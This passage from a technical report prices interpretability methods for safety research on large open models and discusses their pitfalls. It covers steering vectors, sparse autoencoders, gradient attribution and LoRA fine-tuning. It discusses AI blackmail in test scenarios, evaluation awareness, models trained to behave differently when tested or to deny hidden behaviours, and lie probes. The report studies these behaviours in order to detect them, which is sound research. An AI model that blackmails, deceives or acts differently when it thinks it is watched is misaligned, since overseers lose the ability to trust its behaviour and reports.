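The scenario is probably part of the explanation. Suppose the probability of blackmail is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is a hidden score. Adding 1 to z raises a 50% rate to 73%, but raises a 1% rate to only 2.7%. If the rate starts near 50%, as it did for Gemma 3 12B, almost any intervention that affects z will visibly change it. Each scenario therefore needs its own controls.

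The kind of control also matters. GLM-5's residual stream has 6,144 numbers per token, and two random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√6,144, or 0.013. A random vector therefore pushes along any particular direction at about 1% of its strength. The difference between two real sentences lies among the directions the model uses to process text, so adding it is far more likely to affect the decision. If Anthropic's random controls were random directions, that could explain why they had smaller effects than the book vector had on GLM-5, though the models may also differ.

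Even well-chosen contrasts often capture more than their labels suggest. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for five supposedly distinct traits, including autonomy. All five mainly moved the model along the same axis, from deferring to the user to acting on its own. The autonomy vector had a large effect, about one standard deviation, which could have looked specific to autonomy if it had been the only vector tested.

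The result of the study of automated grading on Qwen3.6-27B is similarly ambiguous. Its vector contrasted an automated grader with a human evaluator, and steering towards the automated grader made the model behave worse. A commenter on the post suggested that training had taught Qwen to associate the word "human" with honest and cooperative goals, so steering away from it brings out the opposite traits. If so, the result would have little to do with grading.

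Another reader reproduced the results and separated two parts of the contrast (who evaluates the answer, and by what criterion) by removing the component that the two vectors shared. For a vector v and an unwanted direction u, the calculation is v − (v·u / u·u)u. If v is (0, 1, 0, 1) and u is (0, 1, 0, 0), then v·u and u·u both equal 1, and the result is (0, 0, 0, 1). This takes almost no compute, but the researcher has to know which direction to remove.

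Steering can also create the behaviour it seems to reveal. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) built a vector from one narrow task and found that it made models misbehave broadly. The harmful replies were more coherent and actionable than those of models fine-tuned to misbehave. When a steered model blackmails someone, the vector may have uncovered a tendency that the test was hiding or produced a new one, and checking that the text is coherent can't show which.

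A change in what a model says is not good evidence that its behaviour has changed. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same steering to four open models while they answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risky tasks. The directions that changed the models' answers were largely separate from those that changed their behaviour. A vector that stops a model from mentioning a test may therefore leave its response to the test unchanged.

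The effect of steering strength needs to be checked separately. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, learned a single vector that steers a model for four different tasks at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer well for one task but steer for an unrelated one when added together. He optimised these vectors to behave this way, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary contrast vectors do. But it does show that we can't assume a vector has the same meaning at double the strength, and it is also a reason for care when steering many layers at once.

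*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* found that the effect of steering also varies greatly from one input to the next, and that spurious biases can account for much of this variation. Researchers should therefore test a result from one blackmail prompt on reworded versions of the scenario before generalising from it.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking

The two largest public demonstrations of steering come from Goodfire, which used SAE latents instead of contrasting prompts. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports that steering DeepSeek R1 "required some novel insights".

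Steering R1 from the first token of its reply did not work. R1 tends to open its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, with a stock phrase such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". Steering took effect only after this phrase, possibly because the phrase is so predictable that the model processes it almost as part of the prompt. A researcher can supply the phrase and start steering at the next token, or test several starting points, which multiplies the compute needed for the sweep.

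Most models become incoherent when steered too strongly, but oversteering returned R1 to its original behaviour. A sweep that tried only one weak and one very strong setting could miss the effective range between them, leading researchers to conclude wrongly that the latent has no influence. An ability test wouldn't reveal the mistake, since the oversteered model can look normal.

Goodfire has also steered Kimi K2 Thinking during its chain of thought, but has published only a demonstration, with no rates, controls or ability scores. In a live demonstration for the podcast Latent Space, its staff used a latent for Gen-Z slang to steer a Kimi K2 model of about a trillion parameters. This shows that steering is possible at that size and fast enough to use interactively, but gives little evidence of how reliable it is.

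The demonstration is still more convincing than an uncontrolled blackmail result would be. A random disturbance would be very unlikely to produce an outcome as specific as slang, whereas many disturbances can tip a model towards blackmail when the scenario makes it about as likely as not.

### What the controls add to the bill

A steering study of a yes-or-no behaviour such as blackmail needs vectors from unrelated sentences, scaled to push as hard as the targeted one. Suppose a group builds N of them, takes the largest effect that each vector has at any strength, and finds that k controls match or exceed the targeted vector. If the meaning of the vector made no difference, the probability of the targeted vector ranking that high would be

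p = (1 + k) / (1 + N).

With three control vectors, the lowest possible p-value is 0.25, so the evidence is weak even if the targeted vector has a larger effect than every control. With 19 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05. Each control has to be tested at the same strengths as the targeted vector. If the targeted vector is tested at six strengths and each control at only one, the targeted vector has six chances to produce a large effect and each control has one.

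The table gives the estimated cost of such a study on a model that fits on one eight-H200 node, such as GLM-5 in FP8. The estimates use the earlier assumptions of 500 generated tokens per second, $40 per node-hour and $5 per million tokens for a judge model to read the transcripts. Replies are 4,000 tokens long, except the maths answers, which are 2,000.

| Part of the study | Settings × samples | Generated tokens | Cost |
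|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered baseline | 1 × 400 | 1.6 million | $36 |
| Targeted vector, six strengths | 6 × 100 | 2.4 million | $53 |
| 19 unrelated vectors, six strengths | 114 × 100 | 45.6 million | $1,013 |
| Maths test at every steered setting | 120 × 100 | 24 million | $533 |
| Reworded prompt without steering | 1 × 400 | 1.6 million | $36 |
| Fresh run of the targeted vector and the strongest control | 2 × 400 | 3.2 million | $71 |
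| Judge model | 13,600 transcripts | none | $272 |
| **Total** | | **78.4 million** | **about $2,010** |

The baseline and targeted sweep alone would cost about $109, including the judge. The controls make the study about eighteen times as expensive, mostly because of the 19 unrelated vectors. A small group could still afford this for one scenario and one layer setting. At five layers, the full design would cost about $10,000.

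A common error is to test six steering strengths and report the rate from the best one. This usually overstates the effect, because that strength scored highest partly by luck. Measuring the rate again on new samples at the chosen strength removes this bias.

Rewording the prompt is a way to check whether steering is needed. In the survey of unstated evaluation awareness, removing the system-prompt instructions that asked models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated the awareness, even in capable models. If a prompt change has the same effect on behaviour as a steering vector, the prompt change is easier to interpret and takes far fewer resources to test.

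A group could save about $870, including judge fees, by using the maths test to find, for each vector, the strongest push that doesn't impair the model, then measuring blackmail only at that strength in each direction. But this would miss effects that appear only at intermediate strengths, which R1 and GLM-5 both give reason to expect. A safer way to save money is to generate 20 maths answers per setting first, then generate the other 80 only where the model seems intact.

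Some claims need few of these controls. A developer who wants a vector that reduces harmful replies needs to show that it does so on new prompts and leaves the model's abilities and other behaviour intact. Why it works matters less, so the 19 unrelated vectors are optional. They are also optional for a researcher reporting that a particular vector changed the blackmail rate in a particular scenario, provided the baseline and sample sizes are adequate.

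The unrelated vectors are essential for supporting the claim that a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested. Comparisons between models also need them, since one model may be easier to steer than another.

Null results need a different control. If steering against evaluation awareness doesn't increase misbehaviour, the model may be well behaved, or the vector may have failed, as it would have on R1 if the researcher had started steering at the first token. Before treating a null result as evidence of safety, the group has to show that the vector can change a known behaviour. The type-hint experiment did this by training a model to act differently in tests, but repeating that on a 744-billion-parameter model means fine-tuning it, which takes far more compute than steering.

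## Training sparse autoencoders

Probes and contrast vectors require the researcher to name a property in advance and illustrate it with examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its latents from unlabelled activations, so it is the main white-box tool for finding properties nobody thought to look for. It also requires the most resources of the three methods on a very large model.

### The training objective

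Most recent SAEs follow a recipe from OpenAI, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) set out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. For an activation x of width d and an SAE with n latents, the network computes

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder W_enc computes a score for each latent from the activation x, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder W_dec holds one direction per latent. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the surviving latents' directions, each multiplied by its score, plus an offset b. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to minimise the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

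For example, an SAE with b at zero could represent the toy model's final vector, (1, 1, 2, 1), with two latents. One has the direction (0, 0, 1, 0) and scores 2, and the other has the direction (0.58, 0.58, 0, 0.58) and scores 1.73. With k = 2, the SAE rebuilds the vector exactly. With k = 1, it keeps only the first latent and returns (0, 0, 2, 0), which gives a squared error of 3.

Older SAEs add a penalty to the reconstruction error instead of fixing k, the number of active latents. The penalty, λ‖z‖₁, is the sum of the latents' activations times a constant λ. It shrinks every activation, including those of useful latents, and the researcher has to tune λ to get the desired number of active latents.

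Raising n or k lowers the error but has drawbacks. A high k gives each token a long description that is hard to read, and reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the hidden width. A very high n makes latents narrow. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for each possible activation, but it would explain nothing.

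They also fitted a formula to SAEs on GPT-4, where L is the share of the variance that the SAE fails to rebuild:

L = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term does not depend on n, so adding latents cannot reduce that part of the error. The table gives the formula's results for four sizes.

| Latents | Unexplained, k = 32 | Unexplained, k = 128 |
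|---|---|---|
| 28,672 | 48% | 40% |
| 131,072 | 42% | 34% |
| 1,048,576 (2^20) | 36% | 28% |
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |

The percentages apply to one layer of GPT-4 and will differ for other models. At k = 128, going from 28,672 latents to a million removes less than a third of the error, and this slow improvement probably generalizes better than the percentages do.

### Why larger models are thought to need more

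Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's design. At the same k, the larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced their error less. The usual explanation is that larger models represent more concepts and finer distinctions. No one seems to have published the same comparison for open models between 30 billion and a trillion parameters, so the claim that Kimi K2 needs a million latents is an extrapolation.

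SAEs with more latents need more training text. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65, so going from 28,672 latents to a million takes about ten times as many tokens. Rare concepts are part of the reason, because a concept that appears once in 10 million tokens gives the SAE five examples in a run of 50 million tokens and 300 in a run of 3 billion.

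Goodfire says that training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires tens of millions of tokens for small models and billions for Kimi K2 Thinking. Recent SAEs for small models have used far more than tens of millions. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) used 500 million tokens for an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) used about 3.2 billion for each SAE with 2^20 latents on a 30-billion-parameter model. Token budgets seem to depend at least as much on the number of latents as on the size of the model.

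Some latents stop activating during training and never recover. These dead latents take up memory and do nothing. Anthropic's largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which 12 million were alive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They cut this to 7% in their largest SAE by starting the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

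### How big the SAE is

An SAE with n latents, trained on activations of width d, has about 2 × n × d parameters, split evenly between the encoder and decoder. With 2^20 latents at Kimi K2's width of 7,168, that is 15 billion parameters, or 60 GB in 32-bit numbers. Training also stores a gradient for each parameter and the two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimizer, which brings the total to four numbers per parameter.

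| Target | Latents | Width | Parameters | Weights | Training memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 2^20 | 6,144 | 12.9B | 52 GB | 206 GB |
| Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 or R1 | 2^20 | 7,168 | 15.0B | 60 GB | 241 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2^20 | 16,384 | 34.4B | 137 GB | 550 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, full four-vector state | 2^20 | 28,672 | 60.1B | 241 GB | 962 GB |
| Kimi K2 | 16 million | 7,168 | 229B | 918 GB | 3.7 TB |

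The formula fits Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, which takes 4.3 GB in 32-bit numbers. Llama 70B has a hidden width of 8,192, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), so by the formula the file should hold 65,536 latents. Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.1 8B has the same number of latents.

For a batch of 8,192 tokens and 2^20 latents, the encoder's scores alone add 34 GB. The Kimi K2 SAE would therefore need about 275 GB, which fits on four H100s. The Llama 405B SAE would need about 585 GB, which leaves little spare memory on eight.

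Encoding one token with the Kimi K2 SAE takes 15 billion operations, because the encoder must compute every latent's score before TopK can select the largest. A simple implementation that also runs the full decoder and computes full gradients needs about 90 billion, more than the roughly 65 billion that Kimi K2 uses to process the token. Code that skips inactive latents gets close to 15 billion. On GPUs that sustain 300 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of an H200's 16-bit peak, a pass over 3 billion tokens takes between 42 and 250 GPU-hours. At $5 per GPU-hour, that costs $210 to $1,250, less than the $2,400 spent on the harvest.

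This cost covers one SAE on one layer at one setting of k. Doing this for all 61 layers would cost $13,000 to $76,000 in training alone.

Researchers have proposed smaller designs. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) connects each latent to only some of the residual stream's dimensions, which removes most of the parameters. Its main experiments use a model of 70 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V3, so the saving on models that large is uncertain.

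### Goodfire's SAEs for DeepSeek R1

In 2025 Goodfire released two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which it described as the first public ones for a reasoning model and for any model of that size. Both use activations from layer 37 of 61. Goodfire trained one on its own dataset of reasoning problems, which it also released, and the other on OpenR1-Math, a large public dataset of mathematical reasoning.

The settings file for the mathematics SAE in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* lists an expansion factor of 4 and k = 128. Goodfire defines the expansion factor as the number of latents divided by the hidden width, so the SAE has 28,672 latents. It has 411 million parameters, which take up 1.6 GB, and Goodfire's example code loads it on a CPU. It is less than 3% the size of the million-latent SAE in the table above.

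The SAE needs activations from R1 as input, however, and producing them takes a node of eight H200s. Goodfire therefore also uploaded databases of the texts that activate each latent most strongly. A researcher without a GPU can look up latent 15072, which Goodfire labels "Answer Quickly", and read the passages the label is based on. The databases can't show how a latent responds to a new text. They also include only the strongest activations, so a latent that seems to represent one concept there may respond to something else when weakly active.

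Goodfire first uploaded the wrong file for one of the two SAEs, called the logic SAE in its model card, and replaced it on 17 April. Copies downloaded before then need to be replaced.

The announcement doesn't give the number of training tokens, the reconstruction error or the share of dead latents. If R1 resembled GPT-4, an SAE of this size would leave about 40% of the variance unexplained, although activations from mathematics alone may be easier to reconstruct than those from general text. A group that already has R1 running could measure the error on a million tokens, which at 500 tokens per second would take 33 minutes and cost about $22.

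No published study outside Goodfire appears to have used these SAEs, though there may be private use, since Hugging Face doesn't track their downloads. Outside researchers who wanted to study R1-style reasoning with SAEs used distilled versions of R1, which are smaller models trained to imitate it. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter version, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used versions of up to 32 billion. By contrast, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used Goodfire's existing SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. The cost of running R1 is probably the main reason its SAEs haven't seen similar use, but the missing quality figures probably contributed.

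### The SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire's SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking is less open. The company reported that it trained the SAE on 3 billion tokens at a single layer, and it published a picture of some latents and the steering demonstrations. It did not publish the layer, the number of latents, the value of k or any measure of quality. In June 2026 Goodfire's Hugging Face page listed six models, including the R1 SAEs, but none for Kimi K2 Thinking. The work shows that a company can train an SAE on a trillion-parameter model, but outsiders cannot check how good the SAE is.

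No public SAE appears to exist for Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 or later models of this size. The nearest to Llama 405B is Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, which was trained on layer 50 of 80 and has an average of 121 active latents per token. Goodfire deprecated its hosted demo and API for this SAE in February 2026, according to *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*.

The R1 SAEs might be useful on DeepSeek-V3, because R1 is V3 with further training. OpenAI similarly trained an SAE on the GPT-4o base model and applied it to the finished assistant. A researcher would first have to check that the R1 SAE reconstructs V3's activations about as well as it reconstructs R1's.

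### What developers trained on their own models

Developers have trained far larger SAEs on their closed models than anyone has on an open model above 400 billion parameters.

| SAE | Latents | Training tokens | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2024) | 16 million | 40 billion | One, five-sixths of the way through |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 34 million, 12 million alive | Not given here | Middle layer |
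| OpenAI, GPT-4o (2025) | 2.1 million | 136 billion | Middle layer |
| Goodfire, DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 28,672 | Not published | Layer 37 |
| Goodfire, Kimi K2 Thinking (2026) | Not published | 3 billion | One, not named |
| Alibaba, seven Qwen models (2026) | 32,000 to 128,000 | Not given here | All |

The GPT-4o SAE is the best evidence that sparse autoencoders can help safety research. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to study why GPT-4o gives malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad advice. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the SAE's 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation rose. They then steered the model with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour.

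One of the ten, called the "toxic persona" latent, activates on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed the misbehaviour. It also distinguished the misaligned models from the others, sometimes before tests of their replies showed a problem. The researchers found it without guessing beforehand that a persona was involved, whereas a probe would have needed examples of one.

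Matching that SAE's 136 billion tokens on Kimi K2 would take about 2,700 node-hours at Goodfire's harvesting speed and cost $108,000. The activations would fill almost 2 PB, so the group would have to train on them as it harvested them. Matching the 40 billion tokens OpenAI used for its GPT-4 SAE would cost about $32,000.

Anthropic's SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet is larger still, but the company's researchers believed its set of features was orders of magnitude short of complete. Google DeepMind released SAEs for its small open models, and outside studies have used them. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025), for example, uses those for Gemma 2 9B.

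Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is now the fullest public collection of SAEs. It covers every layer of seven Qwen models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, using a k of 50 or 100. It contains 544 SAEs, counting each layer and setting separately, and the largest has about 840 million parameters. For the two mixture-of-experts models, it also includes wider SAEs, with 64 latents per unit of hidden width instead of 16, to capture finer detail. At that ratio, an SAE for R1 would have about 459,000 latents, sixteen times as many as Goodfire's.

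Another Alibaba team, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), used models of no more than 8 billion parameters. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, they describe SAE training as computationally expensive and the supply of open SAEs as limited.

### Measuring quality

The standard measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. It divides the average squared error by the error from always predicting the mean activation x̄:

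FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), which studied Llama 3.1 8B, used in its main experiments only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance on unseen text. By the GPT-4 formula, no SAE with k = 128 would meet that threshold, however many latents it had. The formula's estimates may not be comparable with the study's figure, because a single strong direction can make the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) misleadingly low.

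If one direction accounts for 90% of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs it perfectly but captures only half of the remaining variance has a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 5%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore also reports the FVU after removing the strongest direction, which is 50% in this example. Groups that train SAEs on large models should report both figures.

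A few tokens with enormous activations can destabilise training. *SAE Interprets MoE* discards activations whose norm is more than 20 times the batch average. Alibaba's team applied a similar filter and found most of these outliers at the first token of a text. In R1, Goodfire found them towards the end of the stock phrase that opens the model's reasoning, so dropping only the first token would leave them in.

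Another test replaces the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text. Compared with setting the layer's activations to zero, OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. But Gao and colleagues also calculated that, with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of its compute. The second figure is much more informative for safety work, because the reconstruction is missing whatever separates GPT-4 from that weaker model.

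The content and length of the training text limit what an SAE can find. An SAE trained on mathematics, like one of the R1 pair, may have no good latent for deception. *Your LLM, Your Style* made about 1% of its training tokens examples of misaligned behaviour, presumably for this reason. Gao and colleagues trained on 64-token passages, which would contain nothing from deep inside a long agent transcript.

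### Whether the latents mean what their labels suggest

Researchers label latents by showing a language model the texts that activate them most, but these labels can be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic scoring method gave the explanation "activates on the word stop" a high score, because the method mostly rewarded explanations for covering all the cases where the latent activates and hardly penalized them for covering cases where it doesn't.

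Latents that seem to represent reasoning have done badly under closer tests. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) took the 100 latents on Llama 3.1 8B that differed most between reasoning text and ordinary text. On one dataset, 83 of them responded to some degree when particular tokens were inserted into other text. The paper then examined 37 context-dependent latents from two datasets, using a language model to look for counterexamples, and found that none were genuine reasoning latents. They responded instead to features such as formal style, conversational phrases and technical vocabulary.

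Goodfire's examples of R1 latents include some for backtracking, which might respond to the model changing its mind or only to words like "Wait". Steering can help distinguish these cases, but Goodfire says it has not studied its steering results systematically. The token-insertion test on Llama used a small model that wasn't trained to reason, so the R1 latents could do better. Repeating the test on R1 would take a few hours on one node.

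Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's main SAE results with open SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Basic feature extraction and steering worked, but steering was sensitive to the layer, strength and context, and latents on similar themes were hard to tell apart. They conclude that the method is not reliable enough for safety-critical uses. Because of the scale gap, they had to assume that an 8-billion-parameter Llama is indicative of Claude 3 Sonnet. An SAE on a 400-billion-parameter model would be a better test.

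Some groups have moved away from SAEs. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results on practical tasks and made SAE research a lower priority (cited in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, 2025). A June 2025 conference paper has the words "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders" in its title (cited in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, 2026).

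### The cost compared with a probe

A group that wants to know whether Kimi K2.5 represents that it is lying could run the probe study priced earlier for about $1,400. An SAE would add to that cost without replacing any of the work, because the group would still need labelled honest and lying replies to identify the relevant latent and test it.

The table assumes 3 billion tokens for the million-latent SAE, in line with *SAE Interprets MoE*, and 300 million for the small one. The labelling cost assumes a judge model reads 2,100 tokens per latent at $5 per million tokens.

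| Item | Probe only | 28,672 latents | 2^20 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest at 14,000 tokens per second | none | $240 | $2,400 |
| Training, one run | under $1 | under $5 | $210–1,250 |
| Labelling every latent | none | $300 | $11,000 |
| Labelled transcripts and testing | $1,400 | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| **Total** | **$1,400** | **about $1,900** | **$15,000–16,000** |

At 500 tokens per second, harvesting activations would cost $6,700 for the small SAE and $67,000 for the large one. Labelling is the easiest cost to cut. Wang and colleagues narrowed 2.1 million latents to 1,000 before looking closely at any, and labelling 1,000 costs about $11.

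Searching a million latents is also likely to turn up some that separate honest from lying replies by chance. With 50 replies of each kind, the best of a million meaningless latents could reach an AUROC of about 0.78. With 2,000 of each, the figure falls to about 0.55. The group should pick the latent on one half of the data and report its score on the other.

For a property that the group can already define, a probe is the better choice, though a small SAE can still help to explain what the probe detects. *Your LLM, Your Style* uses its SAEs only for this kind of explanation. It expresses its steering directions in terms of SAE latents and interprets those latents from the texts that activate them, but it steers with the original directions. If a lie probe on Kimi K2.5 turned out to consist mostly of latents for role-play instructions, the group would know that the probe had learned to detect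 the prompt rather than lying.

A narrow SAE is another economical choice. *Base Models Know How to Reason* averaged activations over each sentence of the models' reasoning and trained on only 430,122 of these averages per model and layer. At 20 tokens a sentence, generating that much text with R1 would take about 8.6 million tokens and cost around $190, and the averages for one layer would take up 6 GB. An SAE trained on so little data can capture only common patterns, such as backtracking or checking a result, and would miss the rare latents that are the usual reason for training a large SAE.

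## Gradients, fine-tuning and individual experts

Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) all work here on the residual stream, which is a running total of what each component adds. After layer 1 of the toy model, the vector for "locked" is (1.5, 1, 1, −1). A probe can read the 1 in the second place and a steering vector can change it, but neither shows that the attention component put it there. Likewise, finding a lie direction at layer 40 of Kimi K2.5 shows that the information is present by then, but not which part of the model computed it or from what.

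Activation patching directly measures how much a component affects a model's answer. The researcher replaces the component's output with its value from a different prompt, runs the rest of the model, and measures how the answer changes. Each component needs its own forward pass. DeepSeek-V3 sends every token to 8 experts in each of 58 layers, so a 1,000-token prompt produces 464,000 expert outputs. Patching them one at a time means processing 464 million tokens for a single prompt. That would take 9 hours and cost $370 at Goodfire's speed, or 258 hours and $10,300 at 500 tokens per second.

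### What a backward pass costs

Gradients offer a shortcut. Let F be the gap between the model's scores for two possible answers, and let a be a component's output. The effect of replacing a with a′ is approximately

ΔF ≈ (∂F/∂a) · (a′ − a).

Suppose the gradient for the toy's attention output, (0, 1, 0, 0), is (0.2, 0.5, 0, −0.1). Setting that output to zero should then lower F by about 0.5, the dot product of the two vectors. One backward pass produces the gradient for every component at every token, so it can approximate all 464,000 patches. Attribution patching uses this formula directly. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between two inputs, so it needs one backward pass per point. Circuit tracing, Anthropic's method for mapping how latents in different layers influence each other, also computes its links with backward passes.

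A backward pass starts at the output and works back through the layers. At each operation it needs values that the forward pass computed there. For example, if a step multiplied x by y, the gradient for x depends on y. Ordinary inference discards these values as soon as the next step has used them. The table estimates how many of these values there are for DeepSeek-V3, which has 128 attention heads and uses nine experts per token in most layers (eight chosen by the router and one that processes every token).

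| Kept for one token in one layer | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Attention queries, keys, values and outputs | 82,000 |
| Inputs and outputs of nine experts | 129,000 |
| Inner activations of nine experts | 74,000 |
| Residual stream and normalised copies | 43,000 |
| **Total** | **328,000** |

In BF16, this comes to 40 GB for 1,000 tokens and 61 layers. The attention scores add 16 GB, for a total of about 56 GB. This is probably an overestimate, because PyTorch doesn't need all of these values when the weights are frozen.

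A backward pass on one prompt fits in the 457 GB that DeepSeek-V3 leaves free on eight H200s, but a batch of 32 texts of 512 tokens would need more than 655 GB. The usual remedy is to save only the residual stream between layers, which takes 0.87 GB for 1,000 tokens, and rerun each layer when the backward pass reaches it. This keeps the total under 2 GB but requires a second forward pass.

vLLM and SGLang run PyTorch in inference mode, which doesn't record what is needed to compute gradients, and much of their optimized code has no backward pass. Researchers who need gradients have to use Hugging Face Transformers, perhaps through nnsight, or a training framework. Unless the code supports backward passes in FP8, the weights have to be unpacked to BF16. This doubles their size to about 1,340 GB, which takes two H200 nodes or one B200 node.

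### Why gradients mislead in mixture-of-experts models

Suppose a toy router gives four experts scores of 2.0, 1.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and picks the highest. An edit in an earlier layer that raises the second score by 0.15 switches the token to the second expert, and the layer's output jumps. The gradient contains no information about this jump, because the second expert never ran.

*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting errors on Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. The experiments replaced experts in up to three layers while the models answered multiple-choice questions, and compared the predicted change in the answer scores with the actual change. On Qwen, attribution patching identified 54% of the five most influential of the 32 combinations. A baseline that used second derivatives at five points identified 63%. When the later layers' choice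 of experts was kept fixed, that baseline's average error fell from 0.055 to 0.0002, so expert switching caused almost all of the error. Using twenty points instead of five barely helped.

Their own predictor, which estimates the effect of the switches, identified 79%, but it takes more compute than running the patches. Their main results also use 32-bit arithmetic because the gains were smaller in BF16. In 32 bits, DeepSeek-V3 would need 2.7 TB of memory, or three H200 nodes.

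Directly patching a short list of expert outputs is the better choice for most questions about a very large MoE model. Patching only the final token's 464 expert outputs takes 464,000 tokens of computation, or about 15 minutes and $10 at 500 tokens per second. It needs no backward pass, but the group has to write server code that replaces one expert's output.

### Fine-tuning a model to have a known flaw

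To test detectors, researchers need models with known flaws, such as the seven 27-billion-parameter models that Cooney and colleagues trained to deny a hidden behaviour. Training DeepSeek-V3 in the same way by updating every weight would take about 10.7 TB of memory for the weights, gradients and optimizer state in 32-bit numbers. That requires ten H200 nodes, which together cost $400 an hour.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the model adds to it:

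W′ = W + BA

A 7,168 × 7,168 matrix has 51 million weights. At rank 32, A has 32 rows and B has 32 columns, so together they hold 459,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. In the toy model, a rank-1 adapter might have A = (0, 1, 0, 0) and B = (0, 0, 0, 0.5), with B written as a column. It adds half of the second number in the matrix's input to the fourth number in the output, so it acts much like a steering vector whose strength depends on the input.

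LoRA still needs the whole model in memory and a backward pass through it. Together AI, which hosts fine-tuning for models including Kimi K2.5, says trillion-parameter models don't fit on one node for training. Hosted services spread the cost by letting many customers train adapters on one shared copy of the model. The table gives November 2026 prices per million training tokens for Tinker, from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, and for the model host Fireworks.

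| Model | Total parameters | Thinking Machines | Fireworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 552B | $4.98 | $4.98 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594B | $1.50 | not listed |
| GLM-5.3 | 753B | $14.58 | $14.58 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816B | not listed | $18.58 |
| Inkling | 975B | $5.61 | not listed |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1T | $4.84 | not listed |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | not listed | $32.55 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8T | $32.00 | not listed |

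The Kimi K2.6 and Inkling prices are for short contexts of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Longer contexts cost two to three times as much. Neither list includes Llama 3.1 405B. The figure of 753 billion parameters for GLM-5.3 comes from Thinking Machines and is slightly above the 744 billion used elsewhere.

Training three times on 10,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each uses 30 million tokens, which costs $145 on Kimi K2.6, $437 on GLM-5.3 and $977 on Kimi K3. Fine-tuning GLM-5.3 to behave differently in tests, as in the type-hint experiment, would therefore cost less than the $2,010 steering study priced earlier.

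The group should also train a second adapter on harmless text of the same length. *MASCing* (te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can move harmful inputs away from the experts that matter for safety. Without the second adapter, a detector that seems to find the flaw might only be detecting that the model was fine-tuned. LoRA may also make the test too easy, because a small change trained for one purpose could leave a simpler trace than a flaw that emerged over months of ordinary training.

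### Whether the services return activations

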